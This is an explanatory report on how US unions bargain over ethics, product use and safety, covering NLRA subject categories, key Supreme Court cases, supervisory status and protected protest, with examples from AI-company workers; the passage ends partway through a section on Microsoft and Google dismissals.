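# Unions Bargaining over Ethics, Product Use and Safety

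## Unions, collective bargaining and demands beyond pay

A labor union is an organization through which employees deal with their employer as a group. Its main activity is collective bargaining, in which it negotiates with the employer on behalf of a defined group of employees. Most bargaining concerns pay, hours and benefits, but some unions have also bargained over how their members' work affects other people. Nurses have sought limits on the number of patients per nurse, journalists have sought protection for editorial judgment, and dockworkers have refused to handle cargo they objected to. Workers at AI companies have now begun to organize for similar reasons. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that London staff of Google's AI laboratory were preparing in December 2026 to vote on a union, largely because they were worried about military use of their technology.

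In 2025, 10.0 percent of American wage and salary workers belonged to unions, down from 20.1 percent in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). The rate was 32.9 percent in the public sector and 5.9 percent in the private sector. In professional and technical services, it was 1.3 percent. Unions represent 4.4 percent of people in computer occupations, according to Axios in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*.

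Economists long studied unions mainly as a means of raising wages. Freeman and Medoff (1979), in *The Two Faces of Unionism*, called that view seriously misleading. A union also gives workers a voice in the workplace and in politics, and they argued that this voice can improve how firms and society work, though they said their research was far from complete. Workers use that voice when they make demands about ethics, products and safety, and their unions pursue these demands through the same procedures as a demand for a raise.

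### One dispute, from first meeting to ruling

Harrow Labs, an invented example, is a private company that tests drinking water for towns. It employs 40 technicians and 20 chemists. At night it leaves one technician alone with strong acids and a long queue of samples.

Eight employees meet after work. They worry that nobody would find an injured colleague before morning, and that a tired person working alone may pass a contaminated sample. They call an established union, whose organizer asks which jobs belong together. Those jobs would form the bargaining unit, the group that the union represents in negotiations. If the company and the union cannot agree on the unit, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides. The NLRB enforces the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the 1935 law behind most private-sector bargaining in the US. The agency looks for a "community of interest" among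 the employees, according to its guide, *The National Labor Relations Board*. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, the Board may not put professional employees, here the chemists, into one unit with the technicians unless a majority of the professionals vote for it.

The union then needs recognition, the employer's acceptance that it speaks for the unit. Harrow could grant this voluntarily if a majority of the 60 employees signed cards. It declines, so the union follows the election process described on the NLRB's *Conduct Elections* page. The union files a petition with signatures from at least 30 percent of the unit (18 people), and the NLRB holds a secret ballot, decided by a majority of the votes cast. The chemists choose to join the technicians, and the union wins by 33 votes to 20. From that day it is the exclusive representative of all 60 employees, including the 20 who voted against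 it and the seven who did not vote.

When bargaining begins, the union asks for a 6 percent raise and a second person on the night shift. Harrow offers 4 percent and refuses to add the second person. Harrow must meet at reasonable times and negotiate in good faith over wages, hours, safety practices and similar matters, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. But neither side has to make a concession, according to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* page. If good-faith bargaining ends in deadlock, called an impasse, Harrow may put its last offer into effect.

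The employees' main answer is a strike, a joint refusal to work. Even a lawful strike is risky. According to *The Right to Strike*, a summary of the rules by the NLRB's General Counsel, an employer may not fire people who strike for better pay or conditions, but in some circumstances it may replace them. The Harrow employees strike anyway. Samples pile up for six days, the towns complain, and the company settles for a 4 percent raise and two people at night.

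The three-year contract states, "Two qualified employees shall staff the night bench." Harrow also wants assurance that the work will not stop again, so the union accepts a no-strike clause, a promise not to strike while the contract runs. In a real contract, the one in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buffalo Forge Co. v. Steelworkers* (1976), the clause began, "There shall be no strikes, work stoppages or interruption or impeding of work." In return, the union gets grievance arbitration, in which a neutral person makes a binding ruling on whether someone has broken the contract. *The Supreme Court and Labor Arbitration*, an article in the *Labor Law Journal*, cites a 1956 survey in which 91 percent of contracts provided for arbitration and 89 percent had some kind of no-strike clause. This exchange is so standard that courts will imply a promise not to strike over any dispute the parties have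 agreed to arbitrate, even if the contract does not state one.

The next winter Harrow runs short of staff. It schedules one technician for the night and names a chemist, on call at home, as the second person. The employees can no longer simply walk out, because strikers who break a no-strike clause generally lose the law's protection and the company may fire them. There are exceptions for strikes against certain unlawful acts by the employer and for walkouts over abnormally dangerous conditions, but an understaffed night shift might not qualify.

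So the technician goes to the steward, a coworker who handles complaints for the union, and the steward writes up a grievance. The union's business agent or grievance committee then meets more senior managers, and after that full-time union officers meet the company's top management, as Bloomberg Law describes in *The 5 Step Workplace Grievance Process*. Neither side gives way, so they choose an arbitrator, commonly by ranking and striking names from a list, and exchange documents. The arbitrator hears witnesses and issues a final and binding award, as the American Arbitration Association explains in *Labor Arbitration Explained*.

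Harrow objects that scheduling is management's business, not an arbitrator's. A similar objection failed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steelworkers v. Warrior & Gulf Co.* (1960). The employer had hired outside contractors while laying off its own employees, and the contract excluded matters "strictly a function of management" from arbitration. The Court still sent the dispute to arbitration because the exclusion was vague, the arbitration clause was broad, and the parties had left the meaning of the contract to the arbitrator. Harrow's arbitrator rules that a chemist who is asleep at home does not count as staffing a bench. She orders the company to restore the second person and to pay the employees who should have worked those shifts.

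Her power comes entirely from the contract. Without the sentence about the night bench, the technicians would have had nothing to bring to her, however risky the practice. She also cannot order Harrow to retest the water or warn the towns, because the two sides never agreed to that. A union that wants something for the public has to get it into the contract, in words an outsider can apply.

### Four kinds of demand

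The demand for a second person at night is an example of *conditions that protect workers and the public together*, as are limits on patients per nurse. Such demands are the easiest of the four kinds to win. They are plainly about working conditions, so the employer must discuss them and the union may strike for them. Compliance is also easy to check, because anyone can count the people on a shift.

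*Protection of professional judgment* lets skilled employees follow the standards of their occupation without interference or punishment. Harrow's chemists might ask for the right to withhold their signature from a result they think unsound. In a real case, Axios reports that management at the news outlet Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission. The reporters took the matter to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. These clauses are harder to get because they take a decision away from a manager, and harder to enforce because two competent chemists can disagree about whether a result is sound. Still, they concern how employees do their own jobs, and the company still decides what to sell.

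Workers have also sought *control over what is made*. In the 1970s, employees of Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer with military contracts, drew up a plan for civilian products that their plants could make instead. Such demands affect investment and revenue, which owners guard closely, and US law mostly lets owners decide what to make. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer need not bargain over changes in the scope and direction of the business that lie at the core of its "entrepreneurial control". It must bargain only over how those changes affect employees, which is known as effects bargaining. If Harrow stopped making a home test kit, for example, it would have to bargain over layoffs and severance but could refuse to bargain over whether the kit was accurate enough to sell.

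*Control over who may use the product* is harder still, because it involves a customer who is not part of the negotiations or bound by the agreement. Google employees made such a demand in 2018, when they petitioned the company not to renew a contract with the US Department of Defense for AI that they feared would be used in warfare. Under the NLRA, a union may ask an employer to stop dealing with another business, and the employer may choose to do so, but the union may not strike to force it. Such limits are also difficult to police. Harrow's chemists, for example, cannot see what a mining company does with their results after it has paid for them.

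This ranking has exceptions. The Google petition succeeded, as Paslaski (2024) recounts in *Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech*, even though the employees had neither a certified union nor a contract. A company short of cash may resist demands for a second night worker for years. Some demands also belong to two kinds. The DeepMind organizers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Formally, this right protects each employee's judgment, but if enough employees refused the same project, they would in effect veto a customer.

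### Why employees raise such matters jointly

An employee who acts alone on a moral objection usually has little effect. Suppose one Harrow employee refuses to work for the mining company. If the work is interchangeable, the other 59 can cover hers by each doing less than 2 percent more, and Harrow can move her, replace her or wait for her to leave. If 40 refuse, the remaining 20 would have to do three times their normal work.

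In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, 738 of roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days. Paslaski presents this as evidence of what organized tech workers could do for the public. It is good evidence that employees have leverage when they act together, but they were defending a leader most of them wanted, and a demand that might cost the company revenue could divide them.

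Joint action also affects how long a concession lasts. A company under pressure may publish principles or drop a contract, and the protest usually ends there. If managers adopted a policy on their own, they can also withdraw it without the workers' agreement. By contrast, an employer may not change a term in a union contract without the union's consent while the contract runs, and most terms stay in force after it expires while the two sides negotiate a new one. An employer can still wait for the contract to expire, bargain to impasse and impose different terms, at least on mandatory subjects, so the protection lasts for years but is not permanent.

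The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees formed in 2021, deliberately gave up this protection by not seeking certification under the NLRA. It has more than 1,400 members and wants a say in which projects Google's parent company takes on and which governments it works with. Paslaski sees the lack of certification as partly an advantage, because the union can raise any subject. But Alphabet has no legal duty to bargain with it, and anything the union wins is a voluntary promise.

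The economist Mancur Olson explained one reason why acting together is difficult in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some benefits are public goods. *Compulsory Unionism*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, defines these as goods that many people can enjoy at once and from which it is impractical to exclude those who did not help pay. The second person at night protects both the technician who went on strike and the one who kept working and drew full pay. Each employee therefore does best by working while the others strike, but if everyone reasons that way, there is no strike and no second person. This is called the collective-action problem, and the people who hold back are called free riders.

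Unions have partial remedies. Many contracts require everyone in the unit to pay dues or a fee, although 27 states ban such requirements and employees elsewhere may limit their payment to the cost of representation. Loyalty to coworkers also helps. These remedies work less well for demands about products and customers. A raise at least goes to the people who took the risk, whereas safer water mostly benefits townspeople who pay no dues and have no vote in the union. Members may also disagree about whether the product does harm, while few disagree about wanting a raise.

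### The tasks facing a union

A union that wants any of these terms has several tasks, and the early ones limit its options in the later ones. It first has to work out whether the law allows a strike over the demand. Harrow's employees can legally strike over the night shift, but not over every product or customer they dislike. The union must also check which workers the law protects, since some of those who care most may not be covered. Then it chooses what form the demand will take, such as a staffing number, a right of refusal, a permanent safety committee or a plan for a different product. It needs leverage, which can come from a strike, from skills that are hard to replace, or from allies among customers, voters and legislators. To enforce what it wins, it has to know who would notice a breach and what an arbitrator could order. Throughout, it has to keep its members united, including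 those whose jobs depend on the work their colleagues want to stop.

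## Which demands a US employer must bargain over

Whether a private-sector union may strike for a demand depends on how the law classifies its subject. Under section 8(a)(5) of the *National Labor Relations Act* (1935), an employer may not refuse to bargain with the union that represents its employees. Section 8(b)(3) places the same duty on the union. If either refuses, it commits an unfair labor practice, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order it to remedy. Section 8(d) limits the duty to "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment." Government employees bargain under other laws.

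Congress deliberately left the phrase "other terms and conditions of employment" open. In 1947 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a closed list of bargaining subjects, including pay rates, layoffs, vacations and workplace safety. Congress dropped the list from the final law, and the NLRB and the courts have since decided case by case what counts as a condition of employment. Few of the leading cases involved ethics. The rules that apply to a demand about a dangerous product come from disputes over strike ballots, cleaning crews, retired chemical workers and cafeteria prices.

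### Mandatory, permissive and illegal subjects

The basic division comes from *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), a Supreme Court opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*. Employees at a Borg-Warner plant in Wooster, Ohio, had chosen the United Auto Workers to represent them. The company refused to sign any contract without two clauses. One required a secret vote of all employees on the company's last offer before they could strike. The other named only the union's local branch, not the national union, as a party to the contract. The employees went on strike in March 1953 and gave in about six weeks later.

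The Court accepted that the company had bargained in good faith but ruled that it had still broken the law. The ballot clause dealt with relations between the employees and their union, not with a condition of employment, and the other clause excluded the representative that the NLRB had certified. The company was free to propose both clauses, and each would have been enforceable if the union had agreed to it, but the company could not refuse to sign a contract without them. Such subjects are called permissive, while pay, hours and working conditions are mandatory, and a third group of terms is illegal even if both sides want them.

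| | Mandatory | Permissive | Illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the other side discuss it? | Yes | No | No |
| May the union strike for it? | Yes, unless it has promised not to | No | No |
| What happens at a deadlock? | The employer may impose its last offer | The side that proposed it must drop it | Neither side may insist on it |
| What if both sides sign? | The term binds them and usually outlasts the contract while they negotiate a new one | The term binds them until the contract expires | The term is unenforceable |

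An employer can normally impose terms on a mandatory subject only after the negotiations as a whole reach an impasse. The NLRB allows earlier changes if the union is blocking progress, if an economic emergency requires prompt action, or if the change is a regular event such as an annual pay review and the union has had a chance to bargain over it. A union that doubts the impasse is real can file a charge, and the NLRB then decides whether it is.

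A union can argue for a proposal on a permissive subject and offer something in return, such as a smaller raise, but the employer may refuse to discuss it. The NLRB's *Collective bargaining* page lists insisting to impasse on such a subject as an example of a union's failure to bargain in good faith. To avoid this, a union has to be willing to sign a contract without the permissive term. Employees who strike over a permissive subject risk losing the law's protection. Justice Harlan, who dissented in part in Borg-Warner, could not see how anyone can bargain for a proposal without being free to insist on it. He warned that negotiators would be afraid to argue too hard, and he foresaw that the rule would restrict unions as well as employers.

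A signed permissive term is binding, but the law protects it less than a mandatory one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chemical Workers v. Pittsburgh Glass* (1971), a company had agreed with its union to a health plan that covered retirees. After Congress created Medicare, the company offered retirees money toward other coverage if they left the plan. The Court held that retirees' benefits were a permissive subject and that changing a permissive term mid-contract is not an unfair labor practice, so the remedy is a lawsuit for breach of contract. The Court also said that agreeing to a permissive term does not make the subject mandatory in later negotiations. Therefore, if a manufacturer signs a three-year contract with a promise about product design, it can refuse to discuss the promise in the fourth year and drop it without reaching an impasse.

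### How the courts draw the line

Some subjects are mandatory because they are plainly part of the relationship between employer and employee. The Supreme Court read this category broadly in *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979). Ford announced higher cafeteria and vending machine prices at a plant in Chicago Heights, Illinois, and refused to bargain over them. It argued that the matter was trivial and that an outside caterer set the prices. The Court answered that people who work a full shift have to eat, that the employees had cared enough to organize a boycott, and that Ford's contract with the caterer gave it the right to review prices. Ford was also not in the business of selling food to its employees, so bargaining over prices would not interfere with how it ran its business.

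The Court deferred to the NLRB in that case, saying that judges should accept the agency's reading of the law if it is reasonably defensible. The NLRB may get less deference today, because in 2024 the Court told judges to use their own judgment about unclear statutes rather than defer to an agency's reading.

A demand that concerns people outside the workforce must also "vitally affect" the employees' own terms and conditions of employment, the test the Supreme Court applied in the retirees' case. The NLRB had argued that keeping retirees in the insurance plan might lower everyone's premiums, but the Court found this too speculative. It also rejected the argument that money spent on retirees leaves less for current employees, since the same is true of dividends and supervisors' salaries. The Court had earlier accepted a demand that carriers pay a minimum rent to truck owners who drove their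 own vehicles, because if the rent was too low, carriers could use the owner-drivers to undercut employed drivers' wages and replace them.

Under this test, harm to the public does not determine whether an employer must bargain over a demand. The second night worker at Harrow Labs is a mandatory subject because the arrangement protects the technicians, and the benefit to the towns is irrelevant. If the chemists wanted Harrow to warn customers about a flaw in its home test kit, they would have to show a strong effect on their own jobs. They could argue that selling a faulty kit distresses them, but a court that found insurance savings too speculative might well reject distress for the same reason.

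Business decisions that cost people their jobs are the hardest to classify. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer told its maintenance workers' union that an outside firm would take over their work when their contract expired four days later. The firm had promised savings from a smaller workforce, less overtime and lower benefits. The Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained first. It reasoned that the same work would continue in the same plant, the company was investing no new capital, and bargaining could address labor costs. The Court upheld an order to bring the maintenance work back in-house and reinstate the workers with back pay.

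In a concurrence joined by two other justices, Justice Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to limit its reach. He wrote that some decisions, such as buying labor-saving machinery or going out of business, "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control" even if they end jobs. In his view, employers had no duty to bargain over what they produce, how they invest or the basic scope of their business. He said Congress would have to act for workers to gain more control over such matters.

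The U.S. Supreme Court repeated much of his reasoning in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), which still governs most of these disputes. First National supplied cleaners to Greenpark, a nursing home in Brooklyn. It was losing money there and asked Greenpark to raise the weekly fee from $250 back to $500. When Greenpark did not agree, First National ended the contract and dismissed about 35 employees with three days' notice. The employees had voted for a union four months earlier, but the company refused to delay the closing to give the union time to bargain.

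The Court sorted management decisions by their connection to employment. Choices about advertising, financing, and "product type and design" affect employees only indirectly, and the employer need not bargain over them. It must bargain over the order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules, because these are almost entirely about the employment relationship. Closing the Greenpark operation fell between these groups, because it directly eliminated jobs but the company's reason was the profitability of a customer's contract. For such decisions, the Court held that the employer must bargain only if the benefit to labor relations and collective bargaining outweighs the burden on the business.

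The Court ruled for First National, reasoning that the union could not control the fee and that Greenpark had no duty even to consider the union's suggestions. Scribner (1982), in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB*, described the ruling as a further limit on mandatory subjects that overturned a long-standing NLRB policy. For a union that objects to a product, the Court's remark about product design matters more than the balancing test, because it suggests that such a demand would fail without the test being applied.

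### Bargaining over the effects of a decision

First National could close the Greenpark operation without bargaining, but it conceded that it had to bargain over the effects on employees, and it agreed with the union on severance pay. The Supreme Court required effects bargaining to take place "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time," so an employer cannot wait until everyone has left. Typical subjects are severance, transfers to other sites and advance notice.

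Bargaining over a decision's effects gives a union less influence than bargaining over the decision itself, because management has usually made up its mind by then. It still gives the union some leverage, since effects are a mandatory subject and the union may strike over them. A costly severance demand can make a closing less attractive. The Court thought such bargaining might indirectly ensure that management considers the decision carefully.

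The same principle applies when an employer takes on new work. Suppose a chemical company starts making a pesticide that its employees consider harmful. The company can refuse to bargain over whether to make the pesticide, but it must bargain over ventilation, protective clothing and training for the people who handle it. If these precautions are expensive enough, the company may reconsider the product.

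### Safety and the right to information

Employees' own health and safety are mandatory subjects, and the union is entitled to the information it needs to bargain over them. The main case on this right is the D.C. Circuit's *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983), which covered plants of 3M, Colgate-Palmolive and Borden. In 1977 the union at a 3M plant in Minnesota asked for illness and death statistics, the names of all substances in the plant, studies of toxic materials, and records of exposure to radiation and heat. 3M supplied none of it, saying that it kept no illness or death statistics, that a list of substances would not help the union and might reveal trade secrets, and that the union should trust its safety programs.

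The court called the idea that a union must rely on an employer's good intentions about safety "patently fallacious." A union can request information without pointing to an accident or an existing dispute. Information about employees' own pay, hours or working conditions is normally presumed relevant. For anything else, the union must show relevance, which requires only that the information would probably or potentially help it bargain or enforce its contract. Before sharing medical records, employers can remove details that would identify individual patients. If a request is expensive, the union and employer can bargain over who pays, but the expense does not usually justify refusing outright.

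The court gave trade secrets more protection. They made up only a small part of the information the unions wanted, and the court ordered the companies to hand over the rest. It upheld orders to bargain over conditions under which the unions might see the trade secrets. If the two sides could find conditions that protected both, a company that still refused would probably be breaking the law, but if no such conditions existed, the information might stay secret. The court rejected the unions' claim that they were entitled to the trade secrets unconditionally.

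Gevertz, in a law review note on the case, argued that this approach could unduly restrict access to information and the scope of bargaining. The delay supports this criticism, since six years after the 3M employees asked what they were handling, the court's order on the secret substances only required the company to start negotiating. Still, a confidentiality agreement can work. After an accident at the chemical company Hercules, the union wanted its own hygienist, a specialist in workplace hazards, to inspect the plant. According to the court opinion, the NLRB ordered Hercules to admit the hygienist once the union had signed a trade-secret agreement.

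A union's right to information from an employer depends on which subjects the employer must bargain over. For example, a union can find out which solvents its members breathe, but it has no similar right to learn what a customer does with the finished product unless it can connect that information to working conditions or to a term already in its contract.

### Agreements that the law forbids

Some terms are unlawful even if the employer agrees to them. For example, a contract could not reserve promotions for union members, because that would use jobs to encourage membership. For demands about customers and suppliers, the main obstacle is section 8(e), which Congress enacted in 1959. According to the NLRB's *"Hot Cargo" agreements (Section 8(e))* page, the section bars a union and an employer from agreeing that the employer will stop handling another employer's products or "cease doing business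 with any other person." "Hot cargo" means goods from a business that a union wants to isolate.

Congress had already restricted secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. Section 8(e) prevents unions and employers from reaching the same result by contract. An employer may still drop a customer at a union's request, but the two may not make a binding agreement that it will do so. The NLRB treats each enforcement of such an agreement as a new violation, so enforcing even an old clause can break the law.

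The Supreme Court has made an exception for clauses whose real purpose is to protect the employees' own work. The leading case, *National Woodwork* (1967), concerned carpenters whose contract said they would not handle doors that a factory had cut and fitted. According to Justia's case summary, a contractor on a housing project ordered such doors, the union told its members not to hang them, and the contractor switched to blank doors for the carpenters to cut on site. The door manufacturers complained that the clause was a boycott of their products. The Court upheld it because cutting and fitting doors was traditionally carpenters' work.

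The exception covers work that employees do now or used to do and can fairly claim. It also affects subcontracting clauses. In most industries, the NLRB explains, a contract may require subcontractors to match union wages, hours and benefits, which removes the incentive to undercut the employees, but it may not require them to have union contracts. Construction and garment manufacturing have special exemptions.

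An ethical objection to a customer does not fit easily into this exception. A promise not to sell to a mining company preserves nobody's work and closely matches the words of the ban. A clause that let employees refuse to enter the mining company's unsafe tunnels should be easier to defend, because it protects the employees who would have to enter them.

### Six demands from ordinary workplaces

The table applies these rules to invented demands at a factory that makes electric heaters, a supermarket and a bank's call center.

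| Demand | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: test the air in the paint shop for fumes | Mandatory | It concerns the employees' own health |
| Factory: redesign a heater that tips over too easily | Permissive | It concerns product design |
| Supermarket: bargain before replacing cashiers with self-checkout machines | Unsettled | Automation can be a way to cut labor costs or a change in the business |
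| Supermarket: stop buying from a farm that mistreats its pickers | Illegal as a contract term | The store would promise to stop dealing with another business |
| Bank: lower the number of loans each employee must sell | Mandatory | It concerns quotas and workload |
| Bank: stop offering a high-fee loan | Permissive | It concerns which products the bank sells |

Both bank demands could come from the same worry, that employees are pushing loans on people who cannot afford them. The union can strike for lower quotas, which would reduce the pressure to sell, but the bank would still offer the loan. Similarly, the heater workers cannot strike for a new design, but they can bargain over whether the company may discipline someone who reports a defect. Discipline and editorial standards have also been separate questions in disputes over newspaper ethics codes.

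Whether an employer must bargain over the self-checkout demand is unsettled because the leading cases support different answers. Justice Stewart thought that employers could buy labor-saving machinery without bargaining, but he was not writing for the majority. In 1981 the Supreme Court expressly left automation to later cases. The union can rely on Fibreboard if machines do the cashiers' work and the store wants to cut its wage bill, while the employer can rely on First National if the store is becoming a different kind of business. The employer must bargain over effects such as layoffs and retraining in either case.

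As of early 2026, the NLRB had not ruled on whether employers must bargain before replacing union workers with AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge in May 2025 against Llama Productions, arguing that the company had to bargain before replacing performers with AI. The NLRB needs three members to decide cases and had too few for most of 2025. Some unions had begun to withdraw cases that raised new questions, fearing that the members appointed by President Trump would set a precedent against them.

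### The dispute over managers' control

Critics of the present line argue that it assumes managers' freedom is worth more than workers' participation. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, made this case in his First National dissent. He wrote that the Supreme Court's balancing test considered only management's interests and left out employees' interest in keeping their jobs. The majority thought mandatory bargaining over a closing was unlikely to produce more useful ideas than bargaining over its effects already did. Brennan called this speculation and pointed to Chrysler, where concessions by the United Auto Workers had recently helped keep the company in business. He would have presumed that employers must bargain over partial closings, with exceptions for emergencies and for cases where talks would be futile.

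The majority also relied on some weak evidence. It noted that few contracts gave unions a part in decisions about the scope of a business and took this as a sign that such decisions were unsuited to bargaining. But few contracts will mention a subject that employers can refuse to discuss. The balancing test also compares only the benefit to labor relations with the burden on the business. It leaves out the safety of customers and neighbors, an omission that matters for ethical demands.

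The first defense of the line is practical. The majority argued that a company may have to act quickly or in secret, that publicity can worsen its losses, and that a union could use the duty to bargain mainly to cause delay. Managers also need to know in advance whether they may act, because a wrong guess can lead to a large back-pay order. Where labor costs are the real problem, a company already has a reason to talk to the union voluntarily.

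These arguments are strongest for a sudden closing like the one at Greenpark. They are weaker for a product that a company spends two years designing, which leaves plenty of time to talk. Brennan likewise noted that management makes some decisions openly and slowly. A duty to bargain would give the union the right to strike over the product, though not a veto, since the employer could still refuse every proposal. A strike could let a few hundred employees override owners and customers on a matter where the employees might be wrong. Anyone who argues for widening the duty therefore has to explain why employees should have that power, as well as why their advice would be useful.

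Proposals to change the law have mostly been narrower than that. In the late 1970s, sponsors told a U.S. House hearing that they had introduced 12 bills in one session in response to the ruling on retirees, but retirees' benefits are still a permissive subject. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* urged Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills like the PRO Act. The institute, a think tank that favors stronger unions, argues that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs. The versions of the PRO Act that the House passed in 2020 and 2021 would have lifted the ban on secondary boycotts and provided arbitration for deadlocked first contracts, but they would not have made product decisions a mandatory subject.

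The NLRB could expand the duty to bargain somewhat without Congress. The Supreme Court left open whether employers must bargain over automation, so the agency could adopt a presumption like Brennan's for technology that eliminates jobs. Employers would then have to bargain unless they showed that bargaining would serve no purpose. The agency has much less room to require bargaining over products, since the Court named product design as an example of a decision too remote from employment. A union that wants the right to strike over what its employer makes would probably need Congress to pass a new statute or the Court to change its position.

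## Who may join a US union and which protests are protected

An employer's duty to bargain covers only people whom the NLRA counts as employees. The Act excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm and domestic workers and government staff, and the Supreme Court has held that it also excludes managers. A supervisor or manager may still join a union, but the employer need not bargain over that person's job and can generally fire the person for joining. Covered employees may protest together whether or not they have a union. The law protects them much better when they complain about their own working lives than when they object to what their employer sells or to whom.

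### Supervisors and team leads

Section 2(11) of the NLRA lists twelve powers that can make someone a supervisor, including hiring, firing, disciplining, rewarding and assigning other employees and "responsibly" directing them. Having any one of these powers is enough, and so is being able to effectively recommend such an action. But the person must use independent judgment and act in the employer's interest, and an employer that claims someone is a supervisor must prove it, according to Katten's *Labor Board Clarifies Definition of Supervisors Unable To Unionize*.

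The hard cases involve skilled employees who guide less skilled ones. The NLRB once held that a nurse who used ordinary professional judgment to direct aides was not exercising independent judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading 5–4 in *National Labor Relations Board v. Kentucky River Community Care, Inc.* (2001). The majority thought the amount of discretion mattered, not whether it came from professional training.

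The NLRB answered with new definitions in *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006), a case about the charge nurses who coordinated shifts at a hospital in Taylor, Michigan. To assign means to give someone a place or time to work, or significant overall duties. A person responsibly directs others only if management holds that person accountable for the others' work. Judgment is not independent if detailed instructions dictate the choice. Most of the permanent charge nurses were supervisors under these definitions. Littler's *NLRB Clarifies and Expands Key Aspects Supervisory Status Test* explains that those in the emergency department were not, because they did not weigh nurses' skills or patients' needs when handing out work. Nurses who took turns in the role without a regular schedule were not supervisors either. Fisher Phillips' *NLRB Rulings Regarding Supervisors Provide Clarity But May Spark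 Controversy* describes a companion case in which factory leads ran their teams, corrected poor work and moved people around, yet remained employees because guidelines limited their judgment.

Suppose Harrow Labs, the invented water-testing company, has two team leads:

- **Team lead, metals.** Checks four chemists' results, trains new staff and hands out samples from a rota that the laboratory director writes. Reports repeated errors to the director, who investigates and decides what to do.
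- **Team lead, microbiology.** Chooses which of four chemists takes each project by weighing their skills against its difficulty. Recommends raises and dismissals, which the director approves without a separate review. Loses part of her bonus if the team misses its deadlines.

The metals lead is probably an employee and the microbiology lead probably a supervisor, although they share a title. Harrow could remove the metals lead from the unit by giving him real power over his colleagues' pay or assignments, but not just by rewriting his job description, because the NLRB looks at the authority a person actually has.

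### Managers and professionals

The courts created the exclusion of managers. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), which concerned buyers in a manufacturer's purchasing department, the Supreme Court held that the NLRA does not cover people who set an employer's policies and put them into effect. It left the NLRB to decide whether the buyers were managers, and the NLRB later found that they were not.

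In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court held 5–4 that Yeshiva's professors were managers and so fell under the exclusion, because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. The majority added that professionals do not become managers by using judgment on their own assignments. Its example was architects and engineers who lead project teams, whom the NLRB treats as employees even though they plan the work and evaluate team members.

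Yeshiva poses a problem for a union that wants its members to have a say in what the employer makes. If a staff committee regularly decided which products went ahead, the employer could argue that the committee's members had become managers. A right to refuse one's own assignments carries much less risk because it gives nobody power over company policy.

The NLRA covers professional employees, meaning people whose work is mainly intellectual, requires discretion and draws on advanced study. They vote on whether to share a unit with nonprofessionals and on whether they want the union. If most of them reject a shared unit, the NLRB counts their votes on the union separately. An organizer therefore cannot use a large majority of technicians to bring in reluctant chemists.

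### Working conditions, products and the public

Section 7 of the NLRA gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection." In 1962 the Supreme Court held that this right protected seven machinists from being fired for walking out of a bitterly cold shop in Baltimore, even though they had no union and had made no formal demand. The right also covers activity other than walkouts. In a more recent case, an employer fired a man within 90 minutes of discovering a spreadsheet he had made for colleagues to share their salaries, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding that this was unlawful (NLRB, 2026).

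The law can also protect employees who protest about issues beyond their own employer. In *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a paper products company wanted to hand out a newsletter that opposed a state "right-to-work" provision and criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court protected them because employees can improve their position through politics as well as bargaining. But it warned that the link between an activity and their interests as employees could become too weak for the activity to be protected.

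Protests that attack the employer's product are riskier for workers. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, to fire technicians for disloyalty. During a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programs as second-rate but did not mention the dispute. Workers can lose protection even when they do mention the dispute. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise wanted paid sick leave and put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the franchise could fire the organizers because the posters disparaged its food.

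Section 7 of the NLRA does not always protect employees who act out of concern for the public, even when they are right. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline to report excessive heat at an assisted living facility in New York. The NLRB held that they had acted for the residents, not for themselves or their coworkers, so section 7 did not protect their call. State whistleblower laws may protect such reports, but they vary.

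Hospital nurses who complained about staffing have done better. In *Misericordia Hospital* (1980), a federal appeals court protected a nurse who had helped write a critical report for the body that accredited her hospital. In *Valley Hospital* (2007), the NLRB protected a nurse in Las Vegas who had publicly said that low staffing harmed patients. Understaffing gives each nurse more work, so these complaints concerned the nurses' own working conditions as well as patient care. The Orchard Park nurses might have had a stronger case if they had complained that they, too, were working in the heat.

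Under this distinction, employees are better protected if they describe a moral concern as a workplace complaint, and those who speak only for others can go unprotected. Its defenders can answer that Congress wrote a labor law and did not create a general right to criticize an employer. If every objection to a product were protected, section 7 would limit how an employer could respond to almost any political dispute among its staff.

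### Dismissals at Microsoft and Google

In 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had organized a protest over Gaza at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Security staff had repeatedly told them to move it off company property, but they went ahead. The protest invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to a months-old petition. The petition demanded that Microsoft end its cloud contracts with the Israeli government, but it also asked the company to protect employees' pro-Palestinian speech.

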